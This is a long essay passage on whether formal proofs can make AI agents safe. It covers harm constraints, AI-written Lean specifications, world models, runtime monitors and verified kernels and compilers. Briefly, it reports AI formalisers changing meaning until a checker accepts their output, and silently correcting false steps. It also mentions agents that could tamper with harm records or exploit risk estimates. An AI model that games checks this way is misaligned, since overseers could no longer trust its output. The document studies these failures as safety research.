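In *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to define harm precisely enough for a program to reason about it. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni worked on planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner given only a goal may delete someone's thesis to free disk space.

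Their approach was to let people list conditions that the agent must not destroy. Suppose a plan takes the world from a starting state s₀ through states s₁, s₂ and so on to a final state sₙ. For a condition C, they defined two constraints:

```
dont-disturb(C):  if C is true in s₀, it is true in every later state
restore(C):       if C is true in s₀, it is true in sₙ
```

The first suits conditions that people can't do without even briefly, such as a patient's oxygen supply. The second suits things that the agent may disturb if it tidies up afterwards, so that a robot can move a chair away from a door and then put it back. A condition can contain a variable, and then the constraint applies to every object. To protect files without a backup, one could write:

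```
dont-disturb(exists(f) or on-tape(f))
```

The planner enforces this while it builds the plan. Suppose a draft plan deletes the thesis, which exists and is not on tape. The planner compares the listed effects of deletion with the constraint and finds that a condition true at the start would become false. It can then add an earlier step that prevents the violation, here copying the thesis to tape. If no such step is available, it has to abandon the deletion and search for another plan. If the condition was already false at the start, the deletion can stay. For a restore constraint, the planner adds the condition to the goals that the plan must achieve by the end.

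This is a real improvement over a planner given only a goal, and it would have suited the Therac-25. If C were "the beam is off, or the target and filter are in place, or the beam is at electron level", it would be true before treatment began, so the planner could never include a step that turned on the full beam without the filter. However, someone would still have had to think of including the filter in C.

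The constraints don't cover harm through inaction, the second half of Asimov's law. If only the agent's actions can change the modelled world, an agent that does nothing satisfies every constraint, even while a patient chokes. The constraints also protect only what is true at the start, and they treat conditions as either true or false. If a patient is already bleeding, dont-disturb("the patient is not bleeding") permits an action that makes the bleeding ten times worse. A surgeon has to break the skin, and a list of inviolable conditions provides no way to decide how much damage a given benefit can justify.

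The method also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has exactly its listed effects. Those assumptions belong to the world premise. Even if they all hold, the planner prevents only the harms on the list. A designer could try to protect everything by default, but almost any useful action changes something, so the agent could do very little. The designer then has to write exceptions, and each exception can permit too much, as in Smith's contract.

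### When AI models write the specification

AI models now do much of the translation of English into formal statements, which researchers call autoformalisation. Most measurements of their accuracy come from mathematics, where the English is unusually precise, so they probably understate the difficulty of formalising "harmless".

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes two faulty Lean versions of a standard theorem, which states that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set (such as a closed interval) reaches a maximum somewhere on it. One version leaves out "non-empty" and is therefore false. The other changes "some point x is at least as high as every point y" to "for every point y, some point x is at least as high", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements. The second mistake would be more dangerous in a safety specification.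 "Some dose limit is safe for every patient" is a substantial claim, but "for every patient, some dose limit is safe" can be true with a limit of zero.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 227 statements from university textbooks to an agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and get feedback from Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 54 of the 227 statements, almost a quarter. Lean's feedback contributed to the problem, because an agent that keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it can change its meaning. The feedback accounted for most of the rise in well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain failed the check for faithfulness.

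Newer models do far better, so it would be wrong to cite the older agent's error rate as typical of AI models at the end of 2026. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% from each, compared with 21% of its own from a single attempt. A closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations it rejected, and the judge had been wrong about most of the other 50. Judges also miss some errors. A human expert found 3 unfaithful statements among 70 from the older agent that both judges had accepted.

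The study also shows that the intended meaning of a statement can be uncertain. Eighteen of the textbook statements were false as written or had lost their context. On one sample, pairs of the three human reviewers agreed in only 76% to 91% of cases. They could not agree, for example, whether a property that Lean supplies automatically counts as stated. The reviewers were experts reading textbook algebra and topology, where the right answer should be clearer than in medicine.

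A translator should also preserve mistakes, so that a proof attempt can expose them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering correct reasoning steps to make them false and checking whether the formal versions became false too. One correct step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, and the test changed 45 to 51. Kimina, a model trained for formalisation, translated the altered step with x declared as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise can never hold and the false step becomes provable.

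All four specialised systems in the study "silently corrected" many false steps, and the ones that translated true steps best did it most. Four general-purpose models did it much less. The test can't catch every unfaithful translation. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would pass, even though it discarded all the content.

Results for software are less encouraging. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a specification of Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, specifications in the same formal language scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. The models in this benchmark had existing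 code to match, but nothing comparable exists for a description of safety.

### What a checked theorem says about the text beside it

A dispute about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, helps show which translation errors matter for safety. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", with the speed becoming infinite at a point, and published a paper in English with a proof in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two differ. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean lemma needs five. Elsewhere, OpenAI's paper and the Lean code bound the same quantity by different methods and reach different bounds.

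They accepted that the theorem is correct but concluded that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the English argument is. This matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument, but much less to someone who relies on a safety proof. The gate requires that Safe(a) follow from K, whether or not the machine's proof uses the same argument as the accompanying report.

Another of their examples is more worrying for safety, because the translation changes what a definition means. The example defines n as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's standard function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translator can therefore define n with this function, set r = 1/(n + 1), and prove facts about r without noticing that it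 equals 1. A hospital's specification could go wrong in the same way if it required every dose to be at least the smallest dose known to work. For a drug with no effective dose on record, that smallest dose would be 0, so giving the patient nothing would meet the requirement.

Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no AI can decide, for every definition of a certain kind, whether the thing it defines exists. This result has the same limits as the undecidability arguments about containing an AI. A designer can require an existence proof with every definition. The designer will then reject some good definitions that lack a proof, but will not accept a default value by mistake.

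Their examples also include Meta's announcement that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into some 45,000 Lean declarations. One Lean user checked a book that Meta had reported as 56% formalised and found no accurate statements. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, takes a more hopeful view of checked proofs, provided someone first checks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. OpenAI released about 290 papers with Lean code in October, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. The post also shows how to misstate Fermat's Last Theorem by letting the variables be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove that version would fail and find the mistake.

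A slip like this makes the statement too strong, so trying to prove it exposes the mistake. Xena applies similar reasoning to the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom recently had an AI system prove in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which nobody seems to have checked carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

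A definition of Safe doesn't get this kind of support. If its author forgets to include kidney damage, more actions count as safe and the proofs become easier. A successful proof is evidence against errors that make a specification too strict, but almost no evidence against omissions.

The remaining option is for a person to read the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person doesn't need to understand every line of a generated proof, only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are "a much smaller object". In Axiom's case, the definitions take up 5,600 lines, far fewer than the 250,000 lines of Lean that the file draws on, but still a lot to read carefully. Physical things such as kidneys are also harder to define than mathematical objects such as groups.

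Even an expert's careful wording can allow an unwelcome answer. The official Navier–Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, includes an option with an external force acting on the fluid. OpenAI's proof used a very contrived force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no such force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never work without one. The proof met the published specification, as 1 and 14 had met Smith's. Fefferman had included the option deliberately, but many people who cared about the problem had wanted a result without the force. Natalini's *Problemi del millennio* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a paper on blow-up without the force soon afterwards, in November.

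### Testing a specification

Johnson also remarked in the 1990 thread that "Specifications need testing more than anything else." People can test a formula without running any program, by giving it cases whose correct answer they already know. The factoring specification fails when tested with 1 and 14. For a pump, doctors could label a few hundred combinations of patient, drug and dose as acceptable or not, and compare their labels with the formula's results. A designer can also write bad programs, such as one that gives every patient the maximum dose, and check that the formula rejects them. A separate proof that the premises can all be true together would have caught Kimina's impossible x.

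*AIProver* (2026) has an AI model compare each formal statement with the English text clause by clause, then check for anything in the formal statement that isn't in the English. This should catch clauses that the formal statement omits, but it can't catch requirements missing from the English text, and Johnson's English text was already wrong.

Writing a specification twice can expose errors in it if the two teams think differently. Each team writes a definition of Safe without consulting the other, and a program tries to prove the two equivalent. If it finds a case on which they disagree, at least one definition is wrong or the instructions were unclear. Such proofs are feasible but don't always succeed. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted Lean statements that should have meant the same, software proved 113 pairs equivalent and could not settle the other 70. Two teams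 can also agree on a wrong definition, as might have happened if both had heard that the Therac-25 emitted too much power. Having different AI models write the definitions carries the same risk, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

A second safeguard of a different kind is often better. The Therac-20, which preceded the Therac-25, had some of the same software faults, but its hardware interlocks prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous arrangement. The designers of the Therac-25 left out these interlocks and relied on software.

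The most dependable remedy is to prove a narrower property. Suppose a robot arm must never move faster than 25 centimetres a second when a person is within reach. The formula is one line long and anyone can read it. The specification premise is then only that an arm of this weight, moving at this speed, doesn't injure people by hitting them, which engineers can test with a crash dummy. The limit doesn't address the danger of a scalpel in the robot's hand. Johnson's power limit was also a good property of this kind, but it addressed a different hazard.

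Narrow properties therefore depend on a list of hazards, and the length of the list depends on what the machine can do. A radiation machine has a beam, a turntable and a few magnets, so engineers who study it long enough can probably list nearly every dangerous combination. An AI that can send messages, spend money and write programs has no such short list of hazards. The specification premise is believable for the radiation machine but, on present evidence, not for the AI.

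One experiment could change that judgement. Designers would publish a complete definition of Safe for some general-purpose AI and leave it unchanged while other people used the most capable AI models available to search for actions that satisfy it. A panel with no stake in the result would decide which of those actions were harmful. One clearly harmful action would refute the premise. If models at least as capable as the AI behind the gate searched for a long time and found none, that would be good evidence for the premise. If the panel's members often disagreed about what was harmful, no formula could match all of their judgements.

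## Whether the AI's picture of the world can be trusted

The world premise is that every sentence the agent reasons from is true. If a proof relied on a false one, the gate could let a harmful action through even with a perfect definition of Safe. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* opens with a warning system that went wrong in this way.

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's own signals back to it, which the designers had not foreseen. The people who met to assess the threat decided that an attack was very unlikely, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

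The station did not run a logic-based AI, but we can write its mistake as a proof:

```
1  The radar is receiving strong echoes from above the horizon.   sensor reading
2  Strong echoes from above the horizon come from missiles.       general fact
3  There are missiles above the horizon.                          from 1 and 2
```

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, so a proof checker would accept it. Line 1 was true, but line 2 was false. Smith saw no reason to think that a correctness proof would have exposed the problem, because the program and its specification would both have left out the moon.

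Khrushchev's location had nothing to do with radar, but the people at the meeting could use it because they knew that leaders rarely bomb a country they are visiting. A logic-based agent could use his location only if K contained it and the sentences that connect it to missile attacks.

### Program, model and world

Smith distinguished between a program, the world, and a model between them. The model is a simplified version of the world, and people write the program in terms of it. Someone who writes a program to prescribe drugs might model a patient by weight, age and sex, and ignore the patient's taste in music. The designers of automatic traffic lights modelled traffic as pieces of metal that take a certain time to cross a junction. But bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger the detectors, and Smith once saw the lights change while a slow tractor was only halfway across.

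Model theory describes precisely how sentences and programs relate to a model. Smith's main point was that nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. A correctness proof concerns only the program and the model, but systems commonly fail because the model doesn't fit the world.

This is too strong if it means that people have no way to judge a model. Scientists routinely compare models with observations, and Barwise treated the evidence that a model fits as separate from the theorem. But that evidence covers only the situations someone has observed. A radar crew, for example, could have tested line 2 on every clear, moonless night for a month and found no exception.

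People still overlook Smith's point that running a program in a simulator only tests it against the model again, because engineers build the simulator from that model. If the people who forgot to account for the moon had written a simulator for the Thule radar, they would have left the moon out of that too.

### The qualification problem

A logic-based agent needs general rules about what its actions achieve, and almost every such rule has exceptions. McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* discusses this difficulty as the "qualification problem". Its example is the rule that people can use a rowboat to cross a river. They can do so only if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken, and fit each other. However many conditions someone adds, someone else can think of another.

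McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the questioner excludes bridges, he suggests a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

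The designer of K can write the rule in two ways. A strict rule includes every condition and requires the agent to prove each one before it acts. The list of conditions has no end, so the agent never crosses. Under a permissive rule, the boat can cross unless something prevents it, and the agent may assume that nothing does unless its facts imply otherwise.

McCarthy made this assumption precise with a rule he called circumscription. Let A be the agent's facts, and let P be a property such as "prevents the crossing". To circumscribe P in A is to assume the following for every property Q:

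```
If   A stays true when Q replaces P throughout,
and  everything that has Q also has P,
then everything that has P also has Q.
```

As a result, only the things that must have P, given A, have it. Suppose A is the statement that a, b and c are blocks. Taking Q to be "is a, b or c" satisfies both conditions, so we can conclude that there are no other blocks. If someone adds that d is a block, that conclusion no longer follows. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where a proof from some sentences is still a proof after someone adds more.

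The theorem about the gate requires sound inference, but circumscription is not sound, since every sentence in A can be true while the boat has a leak that A doesn't mention. McCarthy said that the conclusions are conjectures, correct only if people have taken all the relevant facts into account. He thought people can rely on such conclusions when solving a puzzle but should treat them as hypotheses when crossing a real river.

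A designer can make the inference sound again by adding the sentence "nothing prevents the crossing except the things on this list" to K. But that sentence is a claim about the world, and the equivalent claim at Thule was false because it left out the moonrise. An agent can't act if it must first prove that every possible obstacle is absent, but if it simply assumes so, it will act even when the assumption is false. In practice, a designer has to choose which obstacles are worth checking for, which for a boat would include leaks but not sea monsters.

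### When two sentences disagree

Long lists of rules and exceptions also make contradictions more likely, and a single contradiction in K makes Safe(a) provable for every action a. Ordinary measurements can contradict each other. For example, a car's wheel sensor might give its speed as 20.0 metres per second while its satellite receiver gives 19.8. If the agent stores both as facts, it can prove that any action is safe, including driving into a river.

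The theorem about the gate still holds, because the two speeds can't both be true and so its premise about the world is false. But a contradiction affects far more proofs than an ordinary false sentence does. The mistake about radar echoes would mainly affect proofs about missiles, while the two conflicting speeds would make the gate let through everything the agent might propose.

The designer can store ranges instead, such as "between 19 and 21". This works until a sensor breaks and its range no longer overlaps with the other one. Some logics stop the contradiction from spreading by forbidding the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q. But the agent needs that step for everyday reasoning, such as concluding that a patient is in bed 2 because she is in bed 1 or bed 2 and bed 1 is empty. Designers also can't rely on checking K for contradictions in advance. No general method can do this for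 every set of sentences in a logic this expressive, and even a consistent K can be false, as the Thule proof shows.

### Agents whose decisions people have verified

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) accepted that nobody can have a precise model of the real world, and set out to prove something narrower. In the machines they study, an ordinary control system steers, and a small logic-based program, the "rational agent", makes the high-level choices. The agent stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as formulas, and a belief is a formula that it treats as true. They use a model checker, a program that runs the agent on every possible combination of incoming information and searches for a run that breaks a given requirement.

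They changed the requirement too. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, write the change as a move from one formula to another:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ ¬bad | At every moment, nothing bad happens |
| □ B ¬bad | At every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad happens |

One of their agents controls a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The proof holds even if the robot leaves behind a survivor whom its sensors missed under the rubble. If they also assume that the sensors detect every survivor and the motors work, they can prove that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. Proofs about McCarthy's control tower also depended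 on a theory of the world.

Fisher and colleagues could not prove that a satellite stays on its path, because fuel venting from a broken line can push it off. They could prove that if the satellite notices it is off the path, it will form an intention to return. Failed proofs exposed bugs, such as the satellite trying to move to two places at once. The group also translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into formulas for an unmanned aircraft. One requires that if the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right.

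Fisher and colleagues defend these weaker guarantees by comparing agents with people. We call pilots safe if they consider all the available information and competently make the safest choice. Aircraft certification usually assumes that pilots do this, but we can prove that a logic-based agent does. Such a proof also distinguishes a robot that caused harm by accident from one that "knew" what it was doing. That distinction would matter to an accident investigator, though passengers care more about whether the aircraft turned.

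A badly informed agent can pass these tests easily. Another rule in the same article is that the agent never intends a goal it believes will eventually lead to something bad. An agent with no beliefs about danger obeys this rule whatever it does. The formula □ B ¬bad is stricter because it requires the agent to believe that all is well, but an agent that permanently stores "nothing bad is happening" satisfies it. So the proofs add little to safety until someone also checks how the agent gets its beliefs. Fisher and colleagues list the accuracy of those beliefs as a separate question that needs other methods.

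Size also limits what can be verified. In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that verifying very large agents was likely to be infeasible, and that the plan was to keep the logical part as small as possible. He hoped that 1,000 rules, or even 100, might replace 100,000. AI models that write proofs may have raised this limit since, but a general AI would need a vast number of facts about the world, and people would have to check whether they were true.

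### A car on a wet road

Dennis and colleagues also applied their method to a car's cruise control. A simpler example shows how a car can crash even when the proof is valid and the decision has been verified.

The car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. According to K, full braking slows it by a = 8 m/s². During braking, the square of the speed falls by 2a with every metre:

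speed² after d metres = v² − 2ad

The car stops when this reaches zero, so the stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 m. A rule to brake fully when the obstacle is 30 m away is therefore provably safe, with 5 m to spare.

On a wet road, the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², so the stopping distance is 400/8 = 50 m. After 30 m the square of the speed is 400 − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160, so the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (roughly 45 km/h), with 40% of its original kinetic energy. The only fault was one false number in K. The proof is still valid, and the agent never chose anything it believed to be unsafe.

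The rule can fail even on a dry road, because the proof assumes that braking starts the instant the obstacle is 30 m away. If the sensor reading arrives 0.3 seconds late, the car has already covered 6 of those metres, and it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) designed safety shields that still work when observations arrive late. These shields override unsafe actions while a system runs. He tested them on simulated cars. If Smith was right about simulators, those tests are good evidence about the shields but much weaker evidence about real roads.

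### Proofs that cover many roads at once

One could reply that the designers should not have relied on a single number. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for proving properties across whole ranges of conditions. The logic extends Hoare's triples to systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion, and people have used it to verify robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

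Platzer's teaching example is a bouncing ball. He proves that a ball released at rest from height H never rises above H, for any H and any strength of gravity. The proof depends on an equation that remains true as the ball falls and bounces, 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is the height, v the speed and g the strength of gravity. The braking example has the same relation between distance and squared speed.

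We can treat the car the same way. Let A be the weakest braking the designers want to allow for, and suppose the car starts braking at a distance of v²/2A. If the real braking a is at least A, the stopping distance v²/2a is at most v²/2A, and the car stops in time.

| Weakest braking allowed for | Braking distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest speed at which 30 m is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (dry road) | 25 m | 21.9 m/s |
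| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 50 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 200 m | 7.7 m/s |

The world premise is now only that the brakes always provide a deceleration of at least A, which is much easier to believe than an exact figure. But a car that allows for ice everywhere has to drive very slowly through town, and no finite stopping distance is enough for every possible a above zero. The range also covers only the quantities that someone thought to vary. A proof for every road surface might still assume that the obstacle stays where it is. In Platzer's logic, people can leave another driver's decisions open so that the proof has to cover all of them, but they have to include that driver in the model first.

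### Checking the model while the system runs

Platzer illustrates the gap between model and world by noting that no car becomes safer if someone renames the bouncing-ball model's file car.kyx and then proves the model. To argue that a model is right for a particular machine, he uses ModelPlex, a method for producing monitors with proofs of their own. Engineers do most of the safety proof in advance, and the monitors complete it with measurements made while the machine runs.

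ModelPlex monitors check each of the controller's decisions before it reaches the motors. If the model doesn't permit a decision, they block it and switch to a safe fallback. They also compare the machine's measured motion with what the model allows. Platzer's proof about the ball assumed that it loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, so a monitor on a real ball would detect the false assumption.

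A monitor could check every tenth of a second that braking has reduced the car's speed by at least 0.8 m/s. On the wet road the speed falls by only 0.4 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm after the first tenth of a second. By then the car is 28 m from the obstacle and needs 48 m to stop. The brakes are already fully on, so there is nothing safer to switch to unless the next lane is clear.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) makes the same distinction. A fallback can handle a bad command if the monitor detects it before it has any lasting physical effect. If the monitor detects a problem only from its physical effects, the fallback would have had to act when the problem began.

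Looking for trouble early helps. If the car had braked hard for a tenth of a second when it was 60 m away, the alarm would have come with 58 m left, which is enough to stop even on a wet road. There was also a little time at Thule, where waiting a minute was a tolerable fallback. A monitor that predicted where approaching missiles should be a minute later might have shown that the echoes weren't moving like missiles. A general AI will often have no tolerable fallback. A surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation, and nobody can take back a message after it has been sent.

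### Keeping several pictures of the world

An agent could consider many models of the world from the start, instead of trusting one until an alarm sounds. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove limits on harm for an agent that doesn't know which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, where one member is right but nobody knows who. If the agent assumes, for each action, the highest risk that any member predicts, it never underestimates the true risk.

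Real theories differ in plausibility. Each starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability that is higher for theories that predicted the data well. The agent ranks the theories by posterior, from highest to lowest, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The agent then rejects any action that is too risky according to at least one of the theories it kept.

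Suppose the car has three theories about the road, and someone proposes braking at 55 m.

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction of the running total | Kept if α = 0.05? | Kept if α = 0.005? | Outcome of braking at 55 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Stops |
| Wet | 0.09 | 0.091 | Yes | Yes | Stops |
| Icy | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | Yes | Crashes |

With α = 0.05 the agent accepts the proposal, and with α = 0.005 it rejects it.

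Under the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by a theory the agent has kept. This covers every action at every moment, even if the agent's own behaviour affects what data it sees. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1, the guarantee would have a probability of about 95% with an α of 0.005, but only about 50% with an α of 0.05.

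Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data that consist of independent samples from a source that never changes. After enough samples, the agent needs to consult only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But the result doesn't establish how many samples are enough, and an agent that acts on the world rarely gets data of this kind.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the agent's list with a prior above zero. McCarthy objected to a similar use of probability in 1980, arguing that people who solve the river puzzle usually don't consider bridges or sea monsters at all, rather than giving them a low probability. If every theory on the list leaves out the moon, no choice of α will add one that includes it. With independent samples, the agent will then settle on the theories closest to the truth on average, and these can be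 badly wrong about a rare disaster. The list could include every possible computer program, but then nobody could compute the posteriors.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem designed so that the candidate theories included the true one. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 hidden codes, and a reward above a threshold caused a fatal explosion. With α close to 1, the method rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent survived but collected little reward. All the codes had equal priors, so a 95% guarantee would need an α of about 0.00005, which in this problem would leave the agent doing almost nothing.

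The experiment also showed how a small permitted risk builds up. One version of the agent knew the true theory and was allowed any action with up to a 10% risk of an explosion. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 turns would die about 93% of the time.

A subtler difficulty is that the agent learns about harm from records. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, so the data can't show which one the agent should use. Bengio and colleagues suggest a small α so that the agent keeps both theories. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the agent can then avoid even the first instance of tampering. They leave open how to calculate the posteriors efficiently and how to prevent an agent from exploiting mistakes in the risk estimates.

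### What would count as evidence

For a narrow system, people can test the world premise directly. A car maker could claim that its brakes always slow the car by at least 4 m/s² on the roads where it may drive at 20 m/s, and then record every emergency stop. A single weaker stop would refute the claim. To be 95% confident that exceptions are rarer than one in a million, the maker would need to record about three million stops without an exception, and it would have to repeat the test in a country with different roads.

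Smith thought modelling was most likely to work in fields with clear, regular categories, such as warehouse stock or the flight paths of arriving aircraft, and much less likely to work in negotiations or anything else that depends on what people intend. A general AI would have to work in both kinds of field, so its designers shouldn't choose where it is tested. Outsiders could put the agent in surroundings that the people who wrote K had never seen, and use their own instruments to find out what was true there. For every proof the gate accepted, they would check the sentences it relied on and count how often one was false, and how often a monitor detected this while a safe fallback remained. If each new setting produced more undetected false sentences, the world premise would not be credible for a general agent. If such sentences became rare, and stayed rare in settings unlike any before,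 people would have good grounds for believing it.

Such trials would be slow, but AI models aren't yet reliable enough to do the checking, so people would still have to measure the road. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, found that trustworthy evidence about what those programs do is increasingly the limiting factor. On one benchmark, the best of thirteen AI judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5. In an analysis of failed attempts at robot tasks, about a quarter involved a success test that contradicted the instructions or required something they didn't mention. Researchers also rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator passes on a real robot.

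## Whether the machine will run the program as proved

The machine premise is that the physical computer executes the code as the abstract machine would. Fetzer was right that no proof can establish this, but verified programs have run on ordinary computers for more than fifteen years, so people can see how often the premise fails. The trusted base also includes compilers, libraries and proof checkers, and these have had faults too.

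### seL4, from the specification to the binary

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, which controls a computer's memory and keeps the other programs apart. The developers of seL4 have proved a chain of theorems about it:

| Theorem | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Security | In a correctly configured system, the specification stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission |
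| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| Binary correctness | The machine code does what the C code says |

Where all three hold, the security guarantee extends to the instructions the processor executes. For some processors and configurations, only some of them hold.

The developers finished the functional correctness proof in 2009. System Knowledge's *seL4 and capability kernels* puts the proof at about 400,000 lines. The verified code is about 10,000 lines, so each line of code took some 40 lines of proof.

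seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers did not prove.

| Assumption | Extent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors | The kernel returns to a program with the wrong values in the registers |
| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Part of the assembly code | The kernel reads an outdated copy of some data |
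| Devices with direct memory access behave | Every such device and its driver | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware matches the model | The whole chip | A cosmic ray changes a bit in memory |

Direct memory access lets a device write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 kernel protects memory using the processor's hardware, so such a device can bypass the protection. Anyone who builds a system on seL4 must leave these devices out, restrict them with extra hardware, or verify their drivers.

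The confidentiality theorem also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, an assumption the developers know to be false. The theorem covers the kernel's stored data but not timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

The developers of seL4 report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. In the same period they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the parts that rest on assumptions about the compiler or the hardware. The same people wrote both kinds of code, so differences in skill can't explain this result, as they might in a comparison between seL4 and another kernel.

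### Eleven compilers and a random program generator

Outside testers have found similar evidence in compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, they had probably found a bug, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance.

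"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler tested, including the verified CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end. One made a program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover the kind of conversion involved in that bug.

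Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, but the model set no limit, so CompCert could generate that instruction with a number too large to fit. The proof was valid for the modeled processor, which differed slightly from the real one. The assembler, an unverified tool that turns instructions into binary, rejected the oversized numbers, so no user got a wrong program.

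The middle part of a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. Csmith found 49 bugs in that part of the compiler GCC and 75 in that part of LLVM, but none in CompCert's, even after about six years of processor time. Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point arithmetic or recursion, so the result doesn't cover those features.

Ordinary compilers were catching up, though. One version of LLVM had miscompiled more than 7% of the random programs, while the newest version Yang and colleagues tested miscompiled about two in a million. In a later run of a million random programs, CompCert produced no detectable errors and GCC produced one. Years of testing and repair had brought GCC close to the verified compiler, at least on programs of this kind.

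### Three verified systems and sixteen bugs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data |
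| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. One year of bug reports for four comparable unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs.

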